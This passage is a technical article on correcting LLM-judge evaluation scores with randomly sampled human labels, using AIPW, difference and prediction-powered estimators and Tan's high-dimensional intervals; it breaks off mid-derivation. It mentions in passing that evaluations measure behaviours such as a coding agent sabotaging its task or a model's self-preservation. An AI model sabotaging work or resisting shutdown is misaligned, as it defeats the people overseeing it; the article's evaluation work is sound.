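# Auditing AI Evaluations with Doubly Robust Confidence Intervals When the Scoring Model May Be Wrong

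## Evaluation scores as an estimation problem

An AI evaluation measures how a system behaves on a set of test cases, such as how often a chatbot's medical advice is correct or how often a coding agent sabotages its own task. Grading open-ended answers usually requires an expert, but experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators now commonly use another AI model, called a judge. The judge's mistakes affect the published score, and nobody knows beforehand how many it will make or whether they will tend to raise or lower the score.

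In causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of treatments, analysts have faced a similar problem for decades. They see only some of the outcomes of interest and fill in the rest with a model that may be wrong. Doubly robust methods add a model of which outcomes get observed, and their results stay valid if either model is correct. Unlike a medical researcher working from hospital records, an evaluator can know exactly why some outcomes are observed and others are not, by randomly selecting the answers that experts will grade and recording each answer's probability of selection. This may be enough to put a trustworthy margin of error around a score produced partly by an unreliable judge.

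### From test case to score

Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom is a typical evaluation pipeline. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as self-preservation. One model works out what to measure, and another invents scenarios meant to provoke the behaviour. The system under test then responds, while another model plays the user and simulates any tool results. A judge scores every transcript from 0 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. In a comparison of 16 models, Anthropic used suites of 100 transcripts and reported the share that scored 7 or more. People labelled 40 transcripts by hand to check 11 candidate judges.

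A little notation covers this pipeline and most others. Number the cases $i = 1, \dots, N$.

- $X_i$ is everything on record about case $i$ before any expert sees it: the prompt, the topic, the system's answer and the judge's score $S_i$.
- $Y_i$ is the reference label, the verdict that the audit treats as correct, usually from a human expert. In the simplest case it is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one.
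- $R_i$ is 1 if the case receives a reference label and 0 if it does not.

The goal is to estimate $\theta = E[Y]$, the mean reference label over the target population, which is the set or distribution of cases that the evaluation's claim covers. If $Y_i = 1$ marks a correct answer, $\theta$ is the system's true accuracy. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) both set up the problem this way, with the human label as the target and the judge's score as cheap information about it.

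The usual practice is to average $S_i$ over all $N$ cases and publish the result. That average estimates how often the judge approves, which is a different quantity. For a judge that returns only "correct" or "incorrect", Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the expected pass rate as

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0),$$

where $q_1$ is the share of good answers that the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of bad answers that it fails. Take a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.8$. A system that is right 90% of the time gets a score of 83%, and one that is right half the time gets 55%. The same judge understates the strong system and flatters the weak one, and a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 28. The two sorts of error can cancel, but only by luck. Even so, as Fiedler notes, it has become common to report raw judge scores with neither a correction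 nor a confidence interval.

### Unlabelled cases as missing data

An expert could have graded any case with $R_i = 0$, so its $Y_i$ is a missing value. The audit's data therefore form a table with complete columns for $X_i$ and a mostly blank column for $Y_i$, and what we can learn from it depends on why the values are missing. In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2008) built an artificial population with a mean outcome of 210 and half the outcomes missing. The observed half averages 200 and the missing half 220, because the same characteristics affect both the outcome and the chance of observing it. Collecting more outcomes in the same way would not close the ten-point gap between the observed average and the population mean. An evaluation has the same problem when reviewers choose transcripts to label because they look alarming or are quick to read.

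Choosing cases at random removes selection bias. Let $\pi_i = P(R_i = 1 \mid X_i)$ be the probability that case $i$ is chosen for a reference label. If $\pi_i is the same for every case, the labelled cases are representative of all cases. If it differs, perhaps because the evaluator wants more labels on medical questions, the analyst can use the known probabilities to reweight the labelled cases.

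Causal inference has the same structure. A patient in a drug trial has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and researchers can observe only one. Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, therefore treat the rule that assigns treatments as a special case of a rule that determines which data are missing. Tan (2018), in *Model-assisted inference for treatment effects using regularized calibrated estimation with high-dimensional data*, calls the estimation of average treatment effects "fundamentally a missing-data problem". Conversely, Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models*, treat a missing value as a counterfactual, the value that would have appeared had someone been able to observe it. In an audit, the missing value is the verdict an expert would have given.

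| Causal inference | Evaluation with a judge |
| --- | --- |
| Treatment indicator: did this person get the treatment? | Label indicator $R_i$: did this case get a reference label? |
| Outcome under treatment, visible only for the treated | Reference label $Y_i$, visible only when $R_i = 1$ |
| Propensity score: chance of treatment, given the person's characteristics | Sampling probability $\pi_i$ |
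| Outcome regression: predicted outcome, given the characteristics | Outcome model $m(X_i)$: the judge, raw or recalibrated |
| Unconfoundedness: given the characteristics, treatment does not depend on the potential outcomes | Given $X_i$, selection for labelling does not depend on $Y_i$ |
| Overlap: everyone had some chance of either treatment | Every case in the target population has $\pi_i > 0$ |

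The match with causal inference is imperfect, but the differences mostly favour the evaluator. Causal inference compares potential outcomes, so at least half of them are always missing, and as Ding and Li point out, no data can show how one person's two outcomes are related. An audit of one system needs only a single mean, equivalent to the average outcome if everybody were treated. The evaluator also chooses the propensity score, whereas the analyst of an observational study has to estimate it because doctors, patients and circumstances determine it.

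### Bias, variance and coverage

In the earlier example, the system's true accuracy is 90% and the judge gives it 83%. With 10,000 answers, the textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82.3% to 83.7% around the judge's average. If an evaluator ignores the judge and pays experts to grade 400 randomly drawn answers, the interval is about four times as wide, roughly 87% to 93%.

The judge's average has low variance, meaning that it would change little if the evaluator repeated the evaluation with fresh cases. But it has a large bias, meaning that its average over many repetitions would be far from the truth. The expert average has higher variance but no bias. Adding cases reduces variance but not bias, so a larger judged test set only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

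A confidence interval is a range that a fixed rule computes from the sample, and its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which that range contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. In the example, the experts' interval comes close to this, while the judge's interval has practically zero coverage. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that coverage describes a long run of intervals from valid applications, not any single interval. Any one interval either contains the true value or misses it, and even experienced researchers get this wrong, according to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. An application is valid only if the assumptions behind the calculation are true, and one assumption behind the judge's interval is that the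 judge's verdicts match the expert's.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth. Suppose an evaluator converts judge scores into predicted expert verdicts using the same table for every topic. If a score of 7 usually means a good answer in dermatology and a bad one in cardiology, no numbers in the table can be right for both. Misspecification can be hard to see from the data. In their simulation, Kang and Schafer gave an imaginary analyst distorted versions of the variables that affected the outcome. The analyst's wrong model still explained 81% of the variation in a sample of 200, and a plot of its errors showed little sign of a problem. It is sensible to assume by default that a language model with a grading prompt is misspecified, because nothing in its construction makes its scores equal the average expert verdict for every kind of case.

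### A fixed benchmark or the questions behind it

The definition of $\theta$ does not specify which cases count. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, as NIST AI 800-3. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to those.

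The point estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be nearly the same, but their uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so repeating the test would change only the system's answers. For generalized accuracy, the questions are a sample from a larger set, so repeating the test would also change the questions, and this extra variation widens the interval. NIST's summary, *New Report*, uses data from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Causal inference makes the same distinction between the average effect in the people studied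 and the average effect in the population they came from.

Random labelling therefore lets an audit generalize from the labelled cases to the $N$ cases that the judge scored, but not to the questions that users will ask next month. Fiedler makes this point in a case study on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, where generalizing beyond the benchmark's questions requires assuming that they represent a broader population. Bloom writes new scenarios on every run, so its natural population is whatever the generator would produce from a given configuration. That population may have little in common with the situations in which people use the model.

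### What agreement with humans leaves out

According to Kim, evaluators' standard procedure for checking a judge is to collect expert ratings on a convenience sample and measure how closely the judge's scores agree with them. If agreement is high enough, they use the judge's scores and leave the expert ratings out of the analysis.

Agreement between model judges and experts varies widely within a single task. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, as well as crowdworkers and language models, rate 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Across 21 dimensions of empathic communication,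 expert-model kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. Kim cites this range as a reason not to replace people with model judges.

Kumar and colleagues are more favourable to model judges, with some reason. Their experts agreed with one another (kappas from 0.11 to 0.84) no better than the model agreed with them, and the model tended to do badly on the dimensions where the experts also disagreed. Part of the low agreement is therefore a problem with the human labels, which needs separate treatment. But the variation across dimensions is a problem for replacing experts with the model, whatever its cause. A high kappa on "gives practical advice" is no evidence of agreement on "demonstrates understanding", and an overall figure hides the difference.

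An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge's errors raise or lower the score. The invented judge above agrees with the experts on 89% of the strong system's answers and 85% of the weak one's, yet its score is further off for the strong system. Rank correlations have the same defect. Anthropic chose the judge for Bloom partly for its Spearman correlation of 0.86 with human scores on the 40 hand-labelled transcripts, but Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores. A judge that scored every transcript one point above the human would keep the order almost intact but raise every 6 to 7, the threshold at which Bloom counts the behaviour as present. The 0.86 is also the best of eleven results on the same 40 transcripts, so it probably slightly overstates how well the chosen judge matches the human ordering.

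Raw percentages of agreement are even worse, because two graders who both pass most answers will often agree by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judge models and 541,000 judgments, found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model. Some judges moved as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so it is risky to validate a judge on one set of cases and use it on another. Even careful studies do this. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 of the AI-written health summaries that Google shows above its search results, using the prompt and settings of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The researchers checked the grader against physicians' grades, but those grades were for the model responses that come with HealthBench, not for Google's summaries. The check almost exactly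 reproduced the macro-F1 (a measure of classification accuracy) from earlier work, 0.707 against 0.709, but it could not show how far, or in which direction, the grader's errors shifted the results for Google's summaries.

Agreement among several judges does not help much either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges on two benchmarks in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people reached only 58 to 66% of the human level. Most of the gap closed on the one criterion with a checkable answer. A judge can also be consistent because it is insensitive to changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges by editing scientific claims and asking whether each claim went beyond its evidence. The judges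 kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit left the correct verdict unchanged, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when they should have.

Judges can still be useful despite these problems. Kim proposes that the judge score every case and experts label a random sample drawn with known probabilities. The estimate then uses the labelled cases to correct the judge's average error. It still depends on the judge's scores, including the mistaken ones, and on the model that turns those scores into predictions. In causal inference, Tan constructed confidence intervals that remain valid when the propensity score model is correct but the outcome model is wrong. An audit that draws its own sample meets the first condition by design, because it sets the sampling probabilities, and its outcome model is almost certainly wrong. The question is whether the audit's interval is also valid when the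 sampling probabilities are known but the judge is wrong.

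## Correcting a judge's score with a random sample of labels

Suppose a judge has scored 10,000 outputs from one system and passed 90% of them. The textbook 95% interval around that figure runs from 89.4% to 90.6%. The evaluator then draws 400 of the outputs at random, and people label them.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes | 316 | 44 | 360 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 32 | 40 |
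| Total | 324 | 76 | 400 |

People passed 324 of the 400 outputs, or 81%. The judge agreed with them on 348 (87%), but it passed 44 of the 76 that they failed and failed 8 that they passed, so it passed 36 too many. Each labelled output represents 25 of the 10,000, so the surplus in the whole set is about 900. Subtracting 900 from the judge's 9,000 passes leaves 8,100, a corrected score of 81%.

### The estimator

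In the notation of the previous section, the same calculation is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(X_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\bigl(Y_i - m(X_i)\bigr).$$

The first sum averages the outcome model's predictions over all cases. The second takes each labeled case's residual, which is the reference label minus the prediction, divides it by the case's sampling probability, and adds up the results. Cases without a label have $R_i = 0$ and drop out. Statisticians call this the augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimator because weighting the labels by $1/\pi_i$ would give an estimate on its own, and the predictions augment it.

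In the example, $m(X_i)$ is the judge's raw verdict, 1 or 0, and $\pi_i = 0.04$ for every output. An unlabelled output contributes only the judge's verdict. A labelled output that the judge wrongly passed contributes $1 - 25 = -24$. These contributions are meaningful only as an average over all 10,000 outputs, not as verdicts on individual outputs.

### Why a wrong judge causes no bias

Treat the outputs, the judge's verdicts and the labels that people would give as fixed, so that chance enters only through the draw. Since $R_i$ equals 1 with probability $\pi_i$, the expected value of $R_i/\pi_i$ is 1, and therefore

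$$E[\hat\theta] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(X_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_i - m(X_i)\bigr) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i.$$

Each prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel, leaving the score that people would give if they labelled everything. If the $N$ outputs are a random sample from the target population, that score is an unbiased estimate of $\theta$. Lehtonen and Veijanen (2009) argue that the estimator is unbiased because the predictions are constants.

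The proof does not require the predictions to be accurate. The estimate's expected value would be the same even if the judge passed everything or based its verdicts on the length of the answer. The proof does require every $\pi_i$ to be correct and above zero, and the predictions to be the same whichever cases the evaluator draws. An evaluator breaks the last condition by rewriting the judge's prompt to fit the 400 labels and then measuring the residuals on the same 400 cases, where they will tend to be smaller than on other cases. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this double-dipping. In their test on housing prices, it produced intervals that were too narrow and contained the true value too rarely. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which predicts each case with a model fitted only on other cases.

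A second argument allows the probabilities to be wrong instead of the judge. If $m(X_i)$ is exactly the average label for cases like $i$, the residuals average zero whatever weights the analyst puts on them, so the estimate is unbiased even with the wrong probabilities. Kang and Schafer use the two arguments together to explain why the estimator is doubly robust, but an audit needs only the first, which allows the judge to be wrong.

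### Where the judge's quality counts

If a separate random draw decides whether each case gets a label, $R_i/\pi_i$ has variance $(1-\pi_i)/\pi_i$. The residuals are fixed numbers, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\bigl(Y_i - m(X_i)\bigr)^2.$$

The judge affects this formula only through the residuals, so a better judge makes them smaller and the interval narrower. For a claim about the wider population, the analyst adds $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/N$, the uncertainty that would remain if people had labelled all $N$ cases. Kim interprets the total as the variance of a fully human evaluation plus a penalty for replacing some of the human labels with a model's scores.

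The example fixes the number of labels at 400. For a simple random sample of fixed size $n$, the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \Bigl(1-\frac{n}{N}\Bigr)\frac{S_e^2}{n},$$

where $S_e^2$ is the variance of the residuals around their own mean. The residual is −1 for 44 outputs, +1 for 8 and 0 for the other 348. Its mean is −0.09 and its variance about 0.122. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.122/400}$, or 1.7 points, and 1.96 times that is 3.4 points. The corrected interval therefore runs from about 77.6% to 84.4%. The judge's own interval excludes 81% and does not even overlap with the corrected one.

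The 400 human labels alone give the same estimate of 81%. Their variance is $0.81 \times 0.19 \approx 0.154$, which gives a margin of 3.8 points. Using the judge as well makes the margin slightly narrower, even though the judge's raw score is nine points off. A later section covers how many fewer labels a better judge would require.

Because $S_e^2$ measures spread around the mean residual, the judge's errors widen the interval only if they vary from case to case. If a judge scoring from 0 to 10 gave every output one point too many, each residual would be −1, the variance would be zero, and one label would be enough to remove the error. Wei and Zhu (2026) make the same point in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* about models that predict how people will answer survey questions. The predictions can be too high or too low on average and still help, provided they are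 correlated with the true answers.

This doesn't quite hold when a separate random draw decides whether each case is labelled, because the number of labels then varies. An evaluator who expects 400 labels and gets 380 still multiplies each residual by 25. In the example, this variation would widen the margin from 3.4 to 3.5 points. Dividing the sum of the weighted residuals by the sum of their weights instead of by $N$, one of several variations that Kang and Schafer describe, fixes most of the problem. The estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, because it is now a ratio of two random quantities. Wei and Zhu, who normalise their survey weights in this way, claim only that the estimate approaches the truth as the samples grow.

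### Tuning the correction

When every case has the same chance of a label, the corrected score can also be written as the human average plus an adjustment:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\bigl(\bar S_{\text{all}} - \bar S_{\text{labelled}}\bigr).$$

The bracket is the difference between the judge's average over all the outputs and its average over the labelled ones. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the plain correction, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. In the example, the judge passes 90% of each group, so the bracket is zero and every $\lambda$ gives 81%. The choice of $\lambda$ still affects the margin of error, because the two averages would differ in other random samples.

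Suppose the draw had included 368 outputs that the judge passed, or 92%. The sample would then contain too many outputs that the judge rates highly, so the human average would probably be too high. The plain correction subtracts the full two points, which is too much because the judge's verdict predicts the human one imperfectly. In the table, people passed 87.8% of the outputs that the judge passed and 20% of those it failed, a difference of 68 points. Each extra percentage point of judge-passed outputs should therefore raise the human pass rate by about 0.68 points, so the right adjustment is 1.4 points.

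This 0.68 is the slope from regressing the human labels on the judge's verdicts,

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = \frac{0.061}{0.09} \approx 0.68,$$

and it is the value of $\lambda$ that minimises the variance. With it, the margin falls from 3.4 points to 3.2.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) proposed this tuning for predictions from machine-learning models in *PPI++*. Their formula for a mean divides the slope by $1 + n/N$, where $N$ counts only the unlabelled cases, and would give 0.65 here. The estimate is the same because they compare the labelled cases with the unlabelled ones instead of the whole set, which makes the term in brackets larger by the same factor.

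In the simulations, the outcome followed a standard normal distribution and the prediction was the outcome plus random noise. The tuned interval was about as wide as the plain one when the noise was small, and about as wide as the interval from labels alone when the noise was large. It was much narrower than both when the noise was as variable as the outcome. By the formulas above, the plain residual is then exactly as variable as the outcome, so the plain correction gains nothing, whereas a coefficient of one half cuts the variance in half.

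Tuning uses the same labels to choose the coefficient and compute the estimate, so the estimate is only approximately unbiased. With few labels, a badly estimated coefficient can also add more noise than it removes. Song and colleagues report that, for normally distributed data, tuning improves on using the labels alone only if the absolute correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. With 400 labels the threshold is 0.05, far below the example's 0.52. With 20 labels it would be 0.24. Pass/fail verdicts are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

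### A judge worse than chance

Reversing every verdict in the example, while keeping the human labels, shows how the two versions handle a very bad judge. The reversed judge passes 10% of the outputs and agrees with people on 13%, where chance alone would produce 25%. In the labelled sample, the residual is +1 for 316 outputs and −1 for 32, which averages 0.71. The plain correction is still unbiased even though the judge is wrong about most outputs. It adds the average residual to the judge's 10% and again gives 81%.

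The margin, however, rises to 5.8 points, considerably worse than the 3.8 points from using the labels alone. The tuned version has a coefficient of −0.68, so a pass counts as evidence of a bad output, and its margin is the same 3.2 points as before. A judge that passes 90% of outputs at random falls between these cases. Margins below are in percentage points.

| Judge | Coefficient | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
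| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the example | 0.68 | ±3.4 | ±3.2 |
| Passes 90% at random | 0 | ±4.7 | ±3.8 |
| Example with every verdict reversed | −0.68 | ±5.8 | ±3.2 |

Song and colleagues show that when labels are scarce relative to unlabelled cases, the plain correction gives a narrower interval than the labels alone only if the variance of the predictions is less than twice their covariance with the outcome. This is equivalent to a coefficient above one half, so an informative judge can still make the plain interval wider. In the example, the coefficient is not far above one half.

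Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, warned that even when the probabilities are known, a badly misspecified outcome model can make the doubly robust estimator less precise than simple weighting. They expected serious losses to be rare in practice. That was reasonable for regressions that an analyst fits to the study's own data, but a judge has not been fitted to that data, so its scores may not be on the same scale as the human labels.

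Some implementations restrict $\lambda$ to values between 0 and 1, which would give the reversed judge a coefficient of zero and a margin of 3.8 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that estimating a mean doesn't require this restriction, which they need for computing other quantities, such as logistic regression coefficients. In an audit, though, a clearly negative coefficient is more likely to come from a reversed scale or a misread rubric than from a useful judge, so it is worth finding the cause before relying on the judge.

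### The same estimator in surveys, medicine and machine learning

The formula is about fifty years old. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson published a method for estimating a population total from a survey by weighting each response by the inverse of its sampling probability. This is the estimator above with every prediction set to zero. In 1976 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman studied the difference estimator, which subtracts a known constant from each response before weighting and adds all the constants back afterwards. The constants correspond to the judge's scores.

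Rosén (2000), in *Generalized regression estimation and Pareto πps*, a report for Statistics Sweden, restates their results. They looked for the best combination of a sampling design and an estimator, and proved that the best constants are the expected values of the responses. Nobody knows those values in practice, but the estimator is unbiased under any design and with any constants, so a poor guess only reduces precision. The next step was to compute the constants from a regression fitted to the sample, which gives the generalized regression estimator, or GREG. Rosén says this approach, known as model-assisted, has a "safety-net" in case the statistician has misjudged the model.

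In *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, the biostatisticians Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) wanted to fit regressions when some of the data were missing "either by design or happenstance". Data missing by happenstance are harder to handle, because the analyst has to estimate the probability that each value is observed. Kang and Schafer credit them with independently proposing a more general version of the 1976 estimator, which reduces to it when the target is a mean. According to Bang and Robins, the estimator was first shown to be doubly robust in 1999, by Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins.

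Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, brought the idea to machine learning. They considered a scientist who has a few gold-standard measurements and very many predictions, for instance of protein structures. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) averages the predictions on the unlabelled cases and corrects the result by the average residual on the labelled ones, a correction they call the rectifier. They assume nothing about the predictive model except that its training data are separate from the data under analysis. They also extend the method beyond means to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. The tuned version, PPI++, followed later the same year.

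Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, writes the survey and machine-learning formulas in common notation to prove that they coincide. For a population mean, PPI and the difference estimator are the same expression. PPI++ matches GREG, with $\lambda$ in place of the coefficient from regressing the outcome on the prediction. Kim's proposal for language-model judges belongs to the same family of estimators.

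Mozer complains that the PPI literature has not fully acknowledged its origins in older methods. This is somewhat unfair to the original paper, whose related work section says that its mean estimator is the difference estimator and compares the rectifier to AIPW. Her criticism is fairer to PPI++, which distinguishes itself from survey methods by describing them as limited to simple quantities and not using machine learning. Mozer notes that survey methods can use a random forest as the working model. These origins are reassuring for an evaluator, because they mean that validity with a bad judge rests on a well-studied property of random sampling.

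The equivalence holds only when every case has the same chance of being labeled, as in standard PPI. Song and colleagues warn that if this chance depends on the characteristics of the case, PPI in its original form can converge to the wrong value. An evaluator who deliberately labels some topics at a higher rate than others needs the general formula, with a separate $\pi_i$ for each case.

### Where the traditions differ

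The first difference Mozer identifies is in which accuracy the interval is for. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent of benchmark accuracy, while PPI estimates the equivalent of generalized accuracy. The choice makes little difference in the example, where the margin is 3.35 points for the 10,000 outputs and 3.44 for the population they came from. With only 800 outputs and the same 400 labels, the margins would be 2.4 and 3.6 points, and the evaluator would have to say which accuracy the interval is for.

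A survey statistician usually gets predictions by fitting an explicit model to the same sample that provides the estimate, and can inspect the model to see where it goes wrong. PPI normally takes its predictions from a black box trained on other data. These predictions do not depend on the sample, but the labelled residuals are then the main evidence of where the errors lie.

In a survey, the unlabelled cases are the rest of the population. In applications of PPI they may be a convenience sample or a stream that changes over time, and Mozer asks whether the labelled and unlabelled cases are still comparable. Her example applies directly to judges, because providers often update language models without notice, and one version may score the labelled cases and a later version the unlabelled ones. The old version's residuals are then a poor guide to the new version's errors. Scoring all 10,000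 outputs with one fixed version before drawing the 400 avoids this problem.

The difference between survey statistics and PPI that matters most for AI evaluation is in how they handle comparisons. Survey statisticians routinely make separate estimates for subgroups, whereas presentations of PPI usually show a single correction for the whole sample. Mozer shows that if a researcher applies one pooled correction to both arms of an experiment, it cancels out of the difference between them and leaves a bias equal to the difference between the judge's average errors in the two arms.

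The two systems from the previous section have true accuracies of 90% and 50% but scores of 83% and 55%, so their average residuals are +7 and −5 points. Pooling equal numbers of labels from both gives a correction of +1 point, which moves the scores to 84% and 56%. The gap is still 28 points, when the true gap is 40, and more labels will not change that. Correcting each system with its own labels gives 90% and 50% on average.

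## Confidence intervals with many covariates and a wrong outcome model

The evaluator in the previous section set, and therefore knew, every sampling probability. A researcher working from hospital records has to estimate both the probability of treatment and the outcome, often from hundreds of covariates (the recorded characteristics of each case). Tan built his intervals for this harder setting, in a paper posted in 2018 and published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2020. The intervals require a correct propensity model and several less obvious conditions.

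### Why a consistent estimate can have a bad interval

Double robustness makes an estimate consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the sample grows, but does not guarantee how fast. A confidence interval's width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of cases, labelled or not (papers in this field write $n$). For its coverage to be right, any error it does not account for must shrink faster than that. Otherwise the error never becomes negligible relative to the width, and collecting more data will not correct the coverage.

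The problematic errors here come from fitting the two models. Suppose an evaluator describes each answer by its topic, its length, the judge's score and a few hundred numbers from a text embedding, a numerical summary of the wording. When the number of covariates $p$ is close to or above $N$, ordinary regression fails, and the usual replacement is the Lasso. It adds to the loss function a penalty equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero and shrinks the others. This works well if the truth is sparse, meaning only a few covariates matter.

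Even then, the fitted coefficients have errors of order $\sqrt{\log p/N}$. The logarithm comes from searching through many covariates. A single average of $N$ cases has noise of order $1/\sqrt N$, but the largest of $p$ such averages has noise of order $\sqrt{\log p/N}$, and $\lambda$ has to be about that large to keep irrelevant covariates out of the model.

With a handful of covariates and no penalty, the fitting error is roughly normal, so an analyst can calculate its variance and widen the interval accordingly. This approach does not work with the Lasso because, as Ning, Peng and Imai (2018) point out in *Robust Estimation of Causal Effects via High-Dimensional Covariate Balancing Propensity Score*, its shrinkage can cause a large bias and its errors often do not follow a normal distribution. They also bound the error of their own estimator when one of the two models is wrong and the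 loss functions are not specially chosen. With $p$ above $N$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{s\log p/N}$, where $s$ is the number of covariates in the larger model. The estimate still converges to the truth, but possibly too slowly for the usual interval to be valid.

### Where the fitting errors enter

Write $\hat m$ and $\hat\pi$ for the fitted outcome and propensity models, and $\bar m$ and $\bar\pi$ for the functions they approach as $N$ grows. A correct model approaches the truth. A misspecified one approaches the best fit available to it, and "best" depends on the loss function that the analyst minimises. Tan splits the estimate into $\hat\theta = A + B + C$, where

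$$A = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Bigl[\bar m(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\bar\pi(X_i)}\{Y_i - \bar m(X_i)\}\Bigr],$$

$$B = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\{\hat m(X_i) - \bar m(X_i)\}\Bigl\{1 - \frac{R_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\Bigr\},$$

$$C = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_i\{Y_i - \bar m(X_i)\}\Bigl\{\frac{1}{\hat\pi(X_i)} - \frac{1}{\bar\pi(X_i)}\Bigr\}.$$

$A$ is the estimator of the previous section with the fixed functions $\bar m$ and $\bar\pi$ in place of the fitted ones. It is an average of independent contributions, so the textbook interval works for it, and its expected value is $\theta$ if either $\bar m$ or $\bar\pi$ is correct. The textbook interval does not account for $B$, the effect of errors in fitting the outcome model, or $C$, the effect of errors in fitting the propensity model.

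Now let the outcome model be linear, $m(X) = \alpha^{\top} f(X)$, and the propensity model logistic, $\pi(X) = 1/(1+e^{-\gamma^{\top} f(X)})$, where $f(X)$ lists the covariates and a constant. Each error then becomes a product, exactly for $B$ and approximately for $C$:

$$B = (\hat\alpha - \bar\alpha)^{\top} b, \qquad b = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Bigl\{1-\frac{R_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\Bigr\}f(X_i),$$

$$C \approx -(\hat\gamma-\bar\gamma)^{\top} c, \qquad c = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_i\,\frac{1-\bar\pi(X_i)}{\bar\pi(X_i)}\{Y_i-\bar m(X_i)\}f(X_i).$$

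The vector $b$ measures imbalance, which for each covariate is the gap between its average over all cases and its weighted average over the labelled ones. The vector $c$ measures how much the outcome model's suitably weighted residuals still vary with each covariate.

If both models are correct, $b$ and $c$ contain only noise, so their largest entries are of order $\sqrt{\log p/N}$. The coefficient errors are of the same order, so $B$ and $C$ are of order $\log p/N$, which is small enough to ignore.

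Suppose instead that the outcome model is wrong and the analyst fits it with an ordinary Lasso. Least squares makes the residuals average out against each covariate when all labelled cases have equal weight, but $c$ weights each case by $(1-\bar\pi)/\bar\pi$. This difference doesn't matter if the model is correct, because the residuals then average zero under any weights. A wrong model's residuals are positive for some kinds of case and negative for others, so residuals that cancel under equal weights generally don't cancel under the weights in $c$. As a result, $c$ converges to a nonzero value, and $C$ is of order $\sqrt{\log p/N}$. $B$ has the same problem when the propensity model is wrong, because ordinary logistic regression leaves an imbalance $b$ that does not shrink to zero.

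Ignoring constants, the standard error with $N = 800$ and $p = 200$ is $1/\sqrt N = 0.035$. An error of order $\sqrt{\log p/N}$ is 0.081, or 2.3 times the standard error, and adding cases does not change this ratio. An error of order $\log p/N$ is 0.007, about a fifth of the standard error, and with 80,000 cases it would be about a fiftieth.

All of these orders are upper bounds, so the argument shows that the usual proof fails with ordinary Lasso fits, but not that the interval always fails. Tan says only that "it seems difficult to obtain valid confidence intervals" from such fits if one of the models is wrong.

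### Tan's two loss functions

Tan chooses the loss functions so that fitting the models also makes $b$ and $c$ small. At the minimum of a smooth loss function, the slope in every coefficient is zero. With a Lasso penalty, no slope is larger than $\lambda$. If the slopes of one loss are the entries of $b$ and the slopes of the other are the entries of $-c$, minimising the two losses keeps both vectors near zero, whether or not the models are correct.

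For the propensity model, the function with the right slopes is the calibration loss,

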